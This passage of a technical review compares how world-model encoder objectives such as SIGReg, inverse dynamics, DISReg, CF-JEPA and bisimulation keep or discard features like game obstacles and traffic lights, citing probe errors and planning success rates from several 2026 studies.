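With default settings, SIGReg kept only the score, which rarely changes within four frames, and inverse dynamics kept only the bats. Both lost information that a probe could read from an untrained encoder. The camera, training data and encoder size were the same in every row, so they can't explain the difference.

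Searching for a better weight helped SIGReg considerably in Pong, where the best weight was 100, more than a thousand times the default of 0.09. But the team chose the weights by probing for the objects' true positions, which someone without labels couldn't do. With inverse dynamics, the encoder didn't keep the ball or the score at any weight tested.

Adding a stop-gradient to SIGReg also preserved much of the ball, perhaps because training could no longer directly erase it from the prediction target. But the method wasn't reliable. The error for the bats varied widely between seeds (standard deviation 0.255), and in Dino the same method lost both the dinosaur and the cactus.

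According to the paper's opening figure, SIGReg keeps the bats and the score and loses only the ball, but in the untuned results it lost the bats too. The description better fits a variant that applies SIGReg to the frames of all episodes at once, which had errors of 0.890 for the ball, 0.014 for the bats and 0.005 for the score.

### Obstacles that the player must avoid

In Dino and Golf, the obstacles are the safety-relevant features. The differences between regularizers were large here too.

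| Regularizer | Dino's cactus | Golf's bars | Golf's cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 0.769 | 1.002 | 1.001 |
| SIGReg, tuned | 0.990 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.434 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Inverse dynamics, tuned | 0.398 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| DISReg | 0.011 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.296 |

Tuning SIGReg made the cactus harder to recover. The search minimized the average error over all features, and the error for the clouds fell from 0.248 to 0.059, which outweighed the increase for the cactus. The tuned encoder recorded the sky and the number of hearts almost perfectly, but not the cactus that takes the hearts away. An engineer who chooses a model by its average probe score could likewise choose one that misses an important object.

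In Golf, the encoder trained with SIGReg seems to use its 192 coordinates to encode the wooden background. Its representation barely changed when Karmann and colleagues moved an obstacle, but followed a long, tightly curved path when they shifted the background. We would expect this from an encoder whose coordinates are many functions of one fixed feature, as in the cosine example.

While the encoder trained on Dino with SIGReg, a probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000 and stayed there. Here too, the training loss did not indicate the increase.

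The encoder trained with DISReg retained information about all three obstacles, but its predictor lost some of the detail. After five predicted steps, the error was 0.243 for the cactus, 0.262 for the bars and 0.348 for the cross. A planner that looks several steps ahead would therefore have less information about the obstacles than the encoder's output contains.

These are toy games, and the team tested only one size of encoder. It ran no planner in the games, so the results don't show how often an agent would hit a cactus. The robot-arm test by Bui and colleagues independently supports the result for SIGReg, but the evidence that DISReg preserves obstacles comes only from the team that designed it.

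### Why inverse dynamics keeps what the agent controls

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, use inverse dynamics as the only safeguard against collapse. Besides the usual predictor $g$, they train a network $h$ to work out which action $a_t$ led from one embedding to the next:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2.$$

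If the encoder collapses, $h$ can only predict the average action, so its error equals the variance of the actions. To reduce this error, the encoder has to keep information that helps predict the action.

A feature that the agent doesn't control usually doesn't reveal the agent's action. If the feature also moves unpredictably, recording it raises the prediction loss. Ivashkov and colleagues demonstrated this with images of two dots, one that followed the actions and one that moved at random. The embedding had 64 coordinates, but almost all of its variance lay in two directions, just enough to encode the controlled dot's position. In another experiment, they trained an encoder on images of a triangle whose position the agent controlled but whose rotation was random. A decoder trained to redraw the triangle from the representation produced a rounded blob.

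A fixed feature, such as the score in Pong, is easy to predict, but inverse dynamics doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that the representation may lack information for tasks that don't depend on the training actions, but write that "we consider this a feature rather than a bug". Leaving out information unrelated to the actions makes sense for background clutter, but not for pedestrians.

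When the scene contains no distractors, inverse dynamics and SIGReg keep nearly the same features. On four control tasks with plain backgrounds, nonlinear probes recovered almost every variable from both encoders. The largest gap was in the orientation of a block the agent had to push, with an $R^2$ of 0.987 for SIGReg and 0.882 for inverse dynamics. The agent can turn the block only by touching it, so the block often reveals little about the action, as in the block-pushing test by Boylan and Hokamp.

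Inverse dynamics doesn't always prevent collapse. When Boylan and Hokamp trained a network to predict the action directly, two of three runs collapsed on a task with a two-joint arm. They attribute this to different actions producing similar images. In that case, avoiding collapse reduces the inverse-dynamics error only a little, while shrinking the embeddings still reduces the prediction loss. Their alternative trains the network to pick the right action from $N$ candidates. Its loss is at least $\ln N$ if the encoder collapses, and none of its runs collapsed.

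### Variation across sequences or within them

The experiments with fixed backgrounds suggest that an encoder keeps fixed features if the regularizer requires embeddings to differ between sequences, and moving features if it requires them to differ within a sequence. Karmann and colleagues trained encoders with three versions of SIGReg that can be used to test this. The usual version compares embeddings across episodes, another compares them over time within each episode, and a pooled version treats all frames from all episodes as one batch. The table gives the errors after tuning.

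| Feature | Across episodes | Within episodes | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: score | 0.012 | 1.002 | 0.008 |
| Pong: ball | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| Pong: bats | 0.018 | 0.972 | 0.004 |
| Dino: sky | 0.012 | 1.004 | 0.016 |
| Dino: dinosaur | 0.751 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Dino: cactus | 0.990 | 0.005 | 0.650 |
| Golf: wooden background | 0.110 | 1.002 | 0.377 |
| Golf: ball | 0.909 | 0.984 | 0.312 |
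| Golf: bars | 1.001 | 0.972 | 0.317 |

The rule works well for fixed features but less well for moving ones. Requiring variation only within episodes removed the score, the sky and the wooden background, just as contrastive negatives from the same video remove the reward for encoding them. Among the moving features, the within-episode version kept the cactus better than any other method, including DISReg, but it lost the bats in Pong and almost everything in Golf. The short episodes may partly explain these losses, because they give SIGReg only four embeddings to compare with a Gaussian.

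Pooling gave the lowest average error of the three in Pong and Golf. As with ordinary SIGReg, an encoder that records only the fixed background could satisfy the pooled version if the batch were unlimited. But a real batch has 512 frames from 128 episodes, so this encoder would produce only 128 different embeddings, each repeated four times. SIGReg's squared error, which measures how far the batch is from a Gaussian, would then be about four times as large as for 512 independent samples. An encoder can reduce this error by letting its embeddings change during an episode.

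Inverse dynamics also requires differences within a sequence, but only those that reveal the action, so it keeps the ball in Golf and drops the bars. DISReg, by contrast, rewards visible change whatever its cause. It still doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps a particular object, since the embedding of the difference image could satisfy SIGReg by recording only some of the moving objects. A hazard that stays still, such as a missing machine guard, doesn't appear in the difference image, so only the penalty on the main representation encourages the encoder to keep it.

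### Planning in front of a fixed background

Karmann and colleagues also measured planning on four standard control tasks. They replaced the plain backgrounds with pictures of wood that stayed fixed during an episode and changed between episodes. For inverse dynamics, they predicted the action from the difference between successive embeddings, as *Delta-JEPA* (2026) does. According to that paper, a network that receives both embeddings separately can predict the action from cues in either frame, so training does less to make the encoder record how the scene changed.

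| Regularizer | Moving a cube | Pushing a block | Two-joint arm | Two rooms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 43.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 28.8% | 20.4% |
| SIGReg, pooled | 55.2% | 14.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% | 41.7% |
| Inverse dynamics | 76.0% | 83.6% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 77.2% |
| DISReg | 78.0% | 78.4% | 71.2% | 99.6% | 81.8% |
| DISReg and inverse dynamics | 80.8% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 100.0% | 86.4% |

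The regularizer therefore affected decisions as well as probe scores. Even SIGReg's 43.6% on the cube task isn't evidence of competence, because random actions succeed about 48% of the time in the similar test that Boylan and Hokamp describe. When goals were twice as far away, the averages fell to 11.8% for SIGReg, 59.3% for inverse dynamics and 70.3% for DISReg.

Variation between episodes was still useful. Without the SIGReg penalty on the main representation, DISReg's average success on the nearer goals fell from 81.8% to 65.4%.

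Most of DISReg's advantage over inverse dynamics came from the two-joint arm. With inverse dynamics, a nonlinear probe misjudged the angle of the first joint by 1.16 radians on average, compared with 0.014 for DISReg. Inverse dynamics lost a feature that the agent does control. Boylan and Hokamp's direct version collapsed on the same task.

### Separating what the agent controls

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) keeps both SIGReg and inverse dynamics but splits the 192-number representation into 128 numbers for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. The predictor uses the action only for the controllable part, and the inverse-dynamics network and the planner read only that part. Another loss term penalizes information about the action in the uncontrollable part, while SIGReg keeps both parts spread out.

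Byrd and colleagues tested this with coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image without covering the task. With two rectangles, success on the two-joint arm was 7% for LeWorldModel, 10% for inverse dynamics alone and 48% for CF-JEPA. They suggest that the arm is easy to lose because it is thin and fills little of the image. On the other three tasks, CF-JEPA and inverse dynamics were within 3 points of each other. With 64 rectangles, however, success on block-pushing fell to 27% for inverse dynamics and 57% for CF-JEPA.

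The division lowers performance when there is nothing to filter out. Without rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded 61% of the time with the arm and 78% at pushing the block, compared with published results of 86% and 96% for LeWorldModel. It did better at pushing the block with two rectangles, succeeding 87% of the time. Byrd and colleagues suspect that SIGReg is responsible, because it requires the uncontrollable part to vary even when nothing in the scene is uncontrollable. The encoder may then put information about the block there, where the planner can't read it. Probes support this explanation, since the $R^2$ for the block's position in the controllable part was 0.10 higher when training included rectangles.

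The cube task turned out to be a poor test of perception. Success didn't change when Byrd and colleagues covered the whole scene or turned the camera away from the robot. The actions in this task specify where the gripper should go, so the planner needs only the representation of the goal. High success on the cube task therefore doesn't show that an encoder represents the current scene, either here or in other studies that use the task in the same form.

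CF-JEPA also relies on a strong assumption about the world. If $s^c$ is the controllable part of the scene and $s^u$ is the rest, it assumes that

$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = p(s^c_{t+1} \mid s^c_t, a_t)\; p(s^u_{t+1} \mid s^u_t).$$

The two parts thus never affect each other. A collision between a robot arm and a person breaks this assumption, because the person stops the arm and the arm injures the person. If the encoder has put the person's position in the uncontrollable part, the planner would choose its actions without using that position, though a separate monitor could still read it. Byrd and colleagues say the model would need to be extended to handle a person working beside the robot.

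## Unpredictable signals that matter for action

A person standing beside a robot arm changes what the arm can safely do, even though the arm's commands don't control the person. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes room for such cases by dividing the world into three parts:

$$p(y', w', e' \mid y, w, e, a) = p(y' \mid y, w, a)\; p(w' \mid w)\; p(e' \mid e).$$

A prime marks a value at the next step. The agent's actions, $a$, affect only $y$. Both $w$ and $e$ are exogenous, but of the two, only $w$ influences $y$. For a car, ice on the road is part of $w$ and a passing cloud is part of $e$. CF-JEPA's assumption leaves out $w$.

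A traffic light's colour has no effect on how the car moves, but driving on is safe at green and dangerous at red. If the agent can't predict such a signal, neither a prediction loss nor an inverse dynamics loss obviously trains the encoder to keep it.

### A patch that changes at random

Pendharkar designed the June 2026 study to isolate this case. The main images are 12 × 12 pixels in greyscale. A 3 × 3 patch in one corner takes one of two values. The background is a pattern of waves that shifts in a fixed way at every step, so it is fully predictable.

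The study varies two properties of the patch independently. A controllable patch changes with the agent's action, while an exogenous one does not. A relevant patch determines the reward, which is 1 if the action matches the patch and 0 otherwise. The study also varies the repeat probability, which is the chance that an exogenous patch keeps its value at the next step. At 0.5 the next value is a coin flip, and at 1.0 it never changes. A relevant patch determines the reward equally at every repeat probability, so changing this probability makes the patch more or less predictable without changing its relevance.

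Pendharkar trained the same encoder with six objectives. One reconstructs the image, and the other five are JEPAs with VICReg-style penalties and an EMA target. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy over three seeds, with a repeat probability of 0.5 for the exogenous patches. Chance is 0.50.

| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Exogenous, irrelevant | Exogenous, relevant |
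|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| JEPA | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| JEPA that receives the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Controllability-based JEPA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| JEPA that predicts the reward | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

In the main comparison, the plain JEPA's accuracy on the exogenous, relevant patch was 0.51, against 1.00 for both reconstruction and the reward-trained variant. The estimated mutual information was zero for the JEPA and 0.69 nats, the maximum, for the other two. The encoders that lost the patch had an effective rank between 38 and 42, so they hadn't collapsed. Enlarging the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised the JEPA's accuracy only from 0.51 to 0.56. In a second environment, with a drifting texture and a marker for the agent,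 the plain JEPA and the reward-trained variant got the same scores as before.

The table also shows a weakness in the argument, because the plain JEPA and the JEPA that receives the action both lost the controllable patches too. For the second model, a patch's current value and the action determine its next value, so unpredictability can't explain the loss. According to the paper's introduction, the controllable, relevant case is trivial and every objective should keep it. Perhaps training settled on the background before the predictor had learned what the actions do, as with the controlled dot in the three-dot test.

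Varying the repeat probability gives better evidence. In a 32 × 32 pixel version, the JEPA's accuracy was 0.61 when the patch changed at random and 1.00 when it never changed. Reconstruction scored 1.00 throughout. The patch was equally visible and relevant in both cases, so the difference in the JEPA's accuracy came from the patch's predictability.

Reconstruction scored perfectly when the patch filled 6% of the image, but it may do worse on images from a car's camera, where a distant traffic light fills far less. *Small Features Matter* warns that pixel reconstruction may favour irrelevant exogenous features over small but important ones.

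Inverse dynamics kept the relevant patch only when the agent's actions depended on it. With random actions, its accuracy on the exogenous patch was 0.52. It reached 1.00 when the agent usually chose the rewarded action, because an encoder that records the patch can then infer the action. Pendharkar reasonably treats this as supervision, but recordings of competent drivers contain the same kind. People brake at red lights, so representing the light helps an encoder infer when they brake. This wouldn't help with hazards that drivers failed to notice.

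### Bisimulation and the value of a reward

Bisimulation is a way of deciding which situations an agent may treat as the same. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both, and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train encoders with a graded version that measures how much two states differ. Up to a constant factor, the distance is

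$$d(s_i, s_j) = \max_a \Big( |r_i^a - r_j^a| + \gamma\, W(P_i^a, P_j^a) \Big).$$

$r_i^a$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s_i$, and $P_i^a$ is the distribution of the next state. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula measures that movement with $d$ itself, so it includes differences between states that affect the reward only later.

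In Pendharkar's task, the same action earns 1 for one value of the relevant patch and 0 for the other. Both next values are equally likely in either case, so the second term is zero and the distance is 1. For an irrelevant patch, the distance is 0. Bisimulation keeps the signal that training for prediction encourages an encoder to drop. In a single-seed comparison, Pendharkar measured the gap between the average representations of the two values, adjusted for the spread around them. The gap was 0.105 for the JEPA and about 2.0 for reconstruction.

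A delayed hazard also adds to the distance between states. Suppose that loose cargo on a lorry makes no difference to the reward for three steps and then reduces it by 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between a loose and a secure load is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. If loose cargo falls only once in a thousand cases, the distance shrinks to about 0.0007, and the designer would have to set a much larger penalty for the encoder to represent the hazard clearly.

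In tests on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, Zhang and colleagues found their method much more robust to distractions than reconstruction or contrastive learning. In a simulated highway task, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. Ignoring the weather is unsafe if rain affects the reward, for example by lengthening the braking distance.

The definition takes the maximum over all actions, but their practical method compares only the rewards that the current policy receives. A perfect driver earns the same reward at red and green lights, so this comparison alone could merge the two colours. The method also trains the encoder to estimate the value of each action, which should keep the colours distinct because driving on has a different value at red than at green.

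Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, explain what the reward adds to a JEPA-like objective. A representation that must predict the reward as well as itself can't be constant, because it has to distinguish states that differ in their present or future rewards. They prove that a separate reward model is unnecessary when the encoder also supports the correct value $Q(z, a)$ of every action, because the reward then follows from

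$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big].$$

In a counting experiment by Yu and colleagues, training with a simple reward helped an encoder keep more information than the reward itself. Each image contained between zero and eight objects, and each action added or removed one. The reward was 1 for one particular count and 0 for all others. Training on the reward alone separated the counts only roughly, and training on prediction alone made the representation collapse. Training on both produced nine clusters, one for each count, because counts with the same immediate reward lead to different rewards later. The encoder discarded the objects' shapes, colours and positions. Their guarantee covers only deterministic worlds, so it doesn't extend to a light that changes at random.

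Some methods that use rewards would still drop a traffic light. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes Denoised MDP, a 2022 method that classified information by controllability and relevance to reward, as Pendharkar does. It defined useful information as both controllable and related to reward, so a traffic light, which the agent can't control, would count as noise. *JEPA-Bisim* combines bisimulation with a JEPA world model without predicting rewards. Its tests used changed backgrounds and moving distractors, which the planner should ignore, so they don't show whether the method keeps a signal that the planner needs.

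Pendharkar's task needed few reward labels to recover the patch. With labels on 1% of the 20,000 transitions, the probe's accuracy was 0.72. It was 0.77 with 2%, just above the study's threshold of 0.75 for a retained feature, and 1.00 with 5%. The paper's claim that 2% recovers the patch is generous, since 0.77 is only about halfway from chance to perfect accuracy. Each label was also unusually informative, because the reward and the action together reveal the patch's value exactly, so labelling the reward amounts to labelling the patch. A crash or a near miss reveals much less about the colour of a traffic light, and a driving dataset contains few of either.

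### The case for judging features together

Levy and colleagues replied in October 2026 that an encoder can keep an unpredictable feature if the feature helps predict other features. They derive this from the JEPA loss in four steps. Let $X_t$ be the current image and $Z_t = f(X_t)$ its representation.

1. Suppose that the regularizer forces every encoder's representations to follow the same distribution. Its value is then the same for every encoder, and so is the entropy $H(Z_t)$, the amount of information that the representation holds. Only the prediction loss can favour one encoder over another.
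2. Suppose that the best predictor's errors are Gaussian, with variance $\sigma$ in each of $k$ coordinates. Its loss is $k\sigma$, and its remaining uncertainty about the next representation is $\tfrac{k}{2}\ln(2\pi e\sigma)$ plus a constant. Both increase with $\sigma$, so minimizing the loss also minimizes the uncertainty.
3. The information that the current representation gives about the next one is $I(Z_t; Z_{t+1}) = H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t)$. The first term is fixed, so minimizing the uncertainty maximizes this information.
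4. Let $S$ be the complete set of features that the representation retains, and $Y_t$ their values at time $t$. The representation and these values determine each other, so they carry the same information.

Training to the minimum therefore selects

$$S^* = \arg\max_S\; I(Y_t; Y_{t+1}),$$

where the candidates are sets that some encoder can represent and whose entropy equals that of the representation. Levy and colleagues call the winning set the predictive closure. If features evolve independently and carry equal amounts of information, the winning set consists of the most predictable ones. If they influence one another, the encoder's best choice depends on the combination.

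The uncertainty that training minimizes splits into two parts:

$$H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t) = \underbrace{H(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(X_t; Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}.$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the set's next values that would remain even if the predictor had the whole current image as input. Predictive leakage is the information about those next values that the current image contains but the set's current values do not.

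The derivation's assumptions are idealized. SIGReg tolerates large departures from its target, as Das and Chaudhari showed. Real prediction errors may not be Gaussian, in which case minimizing the loss maximizes only a lower bound on the information. The derivation also assumes that the representation is too small to hold everything in the image. Pendharkar's images contain little besides waves and a patch, yet the JEPA failed to keep the patch even with a representation of 1,024 numbers.

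### The light and the cyclist

Suppose a traffic light turns red or green at random in every frame. A cyclist rides in the next frame if the light is green now, and stops if it is red. The image also shows a fixed background and leaves that flutter at random. The light, the cyclist and the leaves each carry one bit, and the background carries several independent bits. The representation can hold exactly two bits. The table gives the loss for some possible pairs of bits.

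| Features in the representation | Aleatoric uncertainty | Predictive leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and leaves | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Light and leaves | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Cyclist and light | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Cyclist and one background feature | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two background features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the representation encodes the cyclist and the leaves, the predictor can't predict how either will move. It can't predict the cyclist because the light is visible in the image but missing from the representation. If the representation encodes the light instead of the leaves, one bit is still unpredictable, the light's next colour, but the cyclist's next move is certain. The gain in predicting the cyclist offsets the light's own unpredictability, an effect that Levy and colleagues call cross-subsidization.

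They conclude that in a scene like this, an encoder will represent the light whenever it represents the cyclist. The example shows this is too strong, because representing the cyclist and one background feature gives the same loss as representing the cyclist and the light. Representing two background features gives zero loss, so the best encoder ignores the whole junction. The light's connection to the traffic keeps it in the representation only if there aren't enough background features to fill that representation.

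### Four experiments with a tiny representation

Levy and colleagues tested their theory on collages of small CIFAR-10 photographs. They limited the representation to three numbers so that features had to compete even in simple images, and they used SIGReg to prevent collapse. Apart from one steering test, every result comes from three seeds.

In the first experiment, each collage contained two photographs and a small light. At every step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$, the light determined which one was replaced, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always a coin flip. As $q$ rose from 0 to 1, a nonlinear probe became better at reading the light's colour, although the colour was no easier to predict. This is the clearest evidence against judging each feature only by its own predictability. A larger weight on SIGReg weakened the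 effect.

Another experiment tested whether one set of features can displace another. Four photographs formed two pairs, A with B and C with D, and a photograph could reappear in its partner's position in the next frame. Levy and colleagues raised the probability that C was copied to D from 0.60 to 1 and changed nothing else. The encoder then represented C and D better and A and B worse, although A and B were as predictable as before. They point out that adding sensors for an independent, highly predictable process could also displace features of the original scene. An engineer who adds a clock or a steady temperature reading to a camera's input could therefore weaken the representation of an unrelated hazard.

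Predictability doesn't help a group that is too large. As the competing group grew from 2 photographs to 16, with the average copying probability kept the same, accuracy on that group fell at every step. At 16, the encoder represented the unchanged pair A and B better than the group in all three seeds. With a smaller weight on SIGReg, this reversal occurred in only one seed. The size and layout of the photographs also changed with their number, which may have made the larger group harder to read.

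The fourth experiment tested steering by requiring a small decoder to reconstruct a coarse version of photograph C from the representation during training. When this task had a large enough weight, a probe could detect D almost as accurately as C, although the decoder never had to reconstruct D. The representation of A and B tended to get worse. These results come from a single seed.

The experiments confirm the direction of each effect, but three numbers and a handful of photographs aren't enough to estimate how large each effect would be in a model trained on street video. The theory also weights every bit equally, even one that determines whether someone gets hurt.

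### What drops the signal

The two papers agree that Pendharkar's patch is unpredictable and affects nothing in the next image, because the reward isn't part of the image. In Levy and colleagues' terms, the patch adds aleatoric uncertainty and removes no leakage, so both papers predict that a JEPA trained without rewards will drop it. They disagree about whether a traffic light is the same kind of signal. A real light stops cars and starts pedestrians walking, so it helps to predict much of what a camera sees next.

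Real traffic lights are also much more predictable than coin flips. Suppose a light switches every 30 seconds on average, with the same small chance in every frame, and the camera records 10 frames per second. The light then repeats its colour from one frame to the next with a probability of about 0.997, close to the setting at which Pendharkar's JEPA recovered the patch perfectly. The correlation between successive frames is 0.993, but it falls to about 0.51 over 10 seconds. Levy and colleagues attribute the loss of the fast ball in Pong to the same dependence on the time step. Leaving aside the separate problem of the light's small size, a model that predicts one frame ahead is therefore unlikely to drop the light for being unpredictable, but the risk is greater for a model that predicts ten seconds ahead.

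When an encoder drops a coin-flip signal, the prediction term is responsible. Recording the signal raises the prediction loss, as the video results on correlation showed. Changing the repeat probability made the encoder record Pendharkar's patch again, with the regularizer unchanged.

The regularizer fails to protect the signal because it requires the representation to vary, and the moving waves can supply that variation without the patch. The regularizer's weight can still affect the outcome indirectly, as the collage experiments show, by changing how strongly the prediction loss competes with it. Pendharkar tested only one combination of penalties and EMA target, so it's unknown whether another regularizer would have made the model more likely to encode the patch.

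### Auxiliary losses and side information

An auxiliary loss can make the encoder keep a signal that the prediction loss penalizes. Zhu and colleagues used one to recover the red ball in their two-ball task. They trained an extra network to predict the objects' bounding boxes, which can be removed after training. But the white ball's correlation with distances in the representation fell from 0.42 to 0.33. In a version of the task with six uncontrolled balls instead of one, the auxiliary loss raised planning success from 1.9% to 67.2%.

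Someone has to choose the objects and supply their bounding boxes. Zhu and colleagues took the boxes from the simulator and suggest that an object detector could supply them for real video. If the detector missed a hazard, the encoder would miss it too.

The steering experiment suggests an alternative for signals that are hard to label. A loss that requires the encoder to keep the cyclist's movements might also make it keep the light. But the two-bit example shows that this isn't guaranteed, because once one bit encodes the cyclist's movements, using the other for a background feature gives just as low a loss as using it for the light.

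With side information, the designer gives the predictor an extra input that it doesn't have to predict, such as an action. *Text-Conditional JEPA for Learning Semantically Rich Visual Representations* uses image captions this way to make the predictor less uncertain about the hidden parts of a picture. If a caption includes the colour of a hidden warning lamp, the model can encode that colour without raising the prediction loss.

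Levy and colleagues gave the predictor photograph C directly. When C was likely to be copied to D, the encoder usually represented D better. It also represented A better and B worse, which the theory doesn't explain. At the highest copying probability, the encoder represented C worse, presumably because the predictor could get C from the extra input.

Giving the predictor side information is a poor way to protect the signal itself. If the predictor in the two-bit example receives the light's current colour, encoding the cyclist and one background feature gives zero prediction loss, because the cyclist's next move can be predicted from the colour. Encoding the cyclist and the light still gives a loss of one bit, because the light's next colour remains random. Supplying the colour therefore makes the cyclist predictable but removes the reason to encode the light. A planner or monitor that otherwise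 reads only the representation would then have to receive the light's colour separately.

Pendharkar proposes adding a small adapter to a frozen, pretrained JEPA encoder and training the adapter on a small amount of reward data. The adapter could amplify a faint trace of a light in the encoder's output. If the output contains no trace, the adapter would need access to the encoder's earlier layers or the image itself.

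## What large pretrained encoders keep and miss

Whether an adapter can recover a feature depends on what the pretrained encoder has kept. Most of the evidence so far comes from small encoders trained on dots, games and collages. Natural images and video contain more features that help predict one another, but also far more background detail, so encoders trained on them could be more or less likely to keep a given feature.

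Public encoders differ in several ways at once, so a comparison between two of them rarely shows what the regularizer does.

| Encoder | Training data | Training task | Protection against collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | Predict representations of hidden regions | Stop-gradient and EMA target |
| VideoMAE | Video | Reconstruct hidden pixels | None needed |
| VideoPrism | Video, partly with text | Match videos to text and predict hidden regions | Negatives |
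| DINOv2 | Images | Match different views of an image | EMA target and rules that balance its outputs |
| CLIP | Images with captions | Match images to captions | Negatives |

### Opposite actions on the same object

In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) compared frozen video encoders with about 300 million parameters each. They chose 17 pairs of opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge, from a set of first-person kitchen videos. The object and the scene are alike within a pair, so a linear probe has to rely mainly on movement, although the object's final position also differs. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy on these pairs, where chance is 50%, and on a more varied set of 21 actions.

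| Encoder | Opposite actions | Varied actions |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 1 | 67.8 | 82.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 66.0 | 80.3 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 63.1 | 83.0 |
| VideoPrism | 60.7 | 66.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 56.8 | 79.2 |

V-JEPA's lead over pixel reconstruction is much larger for opposite actions than for varied ones. An earlier version of the test kept the verb and changed the object, and VideoMAEv2 did well because recognizing the object was enough. Even V-JEPA's scores are modest, with the best only 18 points above chance.

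Playing videos backwards also changed the V-JEPA models' representations the most. On a larger set of everyday actions, the cosine similarity between representations of the normal and reversed videos was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, 0.62 for VideoMAEv2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference. V-JEPA 1 trained on about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 on 22 million, yet V-JEPA 1 was slightly better at telling opposite actions apart. But the encoders also differ in image resolution, clip length and the kind of training video, and Alrasheed and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with an effect of the training objective. They did not vary the regularizer within any method. Their results are still evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the moving-dot experiments, because an encoder trained with an EMA target on varied natural video captured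 some movement against kitchen backgrounds that hardly change.

Another test used 1,992 videos of people pretending to do 22 actions, such as pouring from a container. V-JEPA was more accurate than VideoMAEv2 on nearly all of the actions. Its lead was wider when the only clue was a lack of contact, as when fingers close on nothing.

The differences also affected planning. The team attached the same kind of predictor and planner to each frozen encoder and tested them on opening drawers and closing doors in a simulator. When images were corrupted or partly hidden, the planner succeeded in 83 of 180 episodes with V-JEPA 2.1, 12 with VideoPrism and 1 with VideoMAEv2.

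Part of the reason may be that a representation can become nearly useless to a probe while barely changing. When random blocks of a video were blanked out, VideoPrism's representation kept a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the original, but a probe's accuracy at classifying 174 actions fell to 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's representation changed more, yet the probe's accuracy was 46.1%.

### Reading a robot's actions

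V-JEPA has no such advantage over pixel reconstruction in a study of robot actions. In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recover a simulated robot's actions from the features of ten encoders. On four tasks that the network hadn't trained on, the $R^2$ was 0.40 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.46 for VideoMAE, which reconstructs pixels. It was much lower for two encoders trained on still images, at −0.01 for Web-DINO and 0.05 for SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP. A negative value means that the network did worse than always guessing the average action.

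The scores depend heavily on which tasks are tested. Over all 26 held-out tasks, V-JEPA 2's $R^2$ fell to about zero and VideoMAE's to −0.19. A probe's success on a few tasks is therefore weak evidence that a frozen encoder represents actions in a generally usable form.

Inverse dynamics helped the large video encoders, as it had helped small world models. After fine-tuning to predict actions, V-JEPA 2 reached 0.86 on the four tasks and VideoMAE 0.83. When Yeom and colleagues shuffled the actions during fine-tuning, V-JEPA 2 reached only 0.18, so the gain came from the correct actions rather than the extra training. Correct actions also beat shuffled ones across all 26 tasks. Web-DINO gained little from fine-tuning on either correct or shuffled actions. Yeom and colleagues didn't change any encoder's protection against collapse during pretraining.

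*The Right Future for Action* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap between video and image encoders on the same family of simulated tasks. A linear probe predicted the robot's next 32 actions from the current representation with an $R^2$ of 0.43 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.41 for DINOv2. The test episodes came from the same collection of tasks as the training episodes, so the probe could probably predict much of the next movement from the appearance of a familiar scene.

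The third encoder, VGGT, which learns the geometry of scenes, scored only 0.27. Yet future changes in its representation were the easiest to predict, with an $R^2$ of 0.40, compared with 0.15 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.13 for DINOv2. An encoder whose future representations are easy to predict can therefore be a poor source of information for acting, which is the concern behind the experiments with fixed backgrounds. But VGGT wasn't trained to make its own future representations predictable, so the result doesn't show that a prediction loss removes information about actions.

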